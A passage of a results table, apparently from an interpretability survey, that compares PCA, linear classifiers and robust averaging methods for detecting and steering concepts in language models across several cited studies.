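| PCA | Steering or causal test | 4 | 21 points less accurate on average for Im and Li; less than half the score on AxBench; no valid code translations; 5 points fewer reversed sentiment verdicts |
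| Linear or logistic classifier | Detection | 3 | 9 points more accurate on sentiment; nearly equal on AxBench; within 3 points for Karlekar and colleagues on Gemma-2B |
| Linear or logistic classifier | Steering or causal test | 6 | 18 points less accurate on average for Im and Li; less than half the score on AxBench; 9 points less steering success on average for Zhao and colleagues; better at translating code; nearly equal on sentiment; Karlekar and colleagues also tested both |
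| Geometric median | Detection or steering quality | 0 | Untested; Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured its cosine with the mean and whether a model noticed it |
| Coordinate-wise median | Detection or steering quality | 0 | Untested |
| Trimmed mean | Detection or steering quality | 0 | Untested here; the earlier corruption experiments tried a related method, coordinate-wise pruning |
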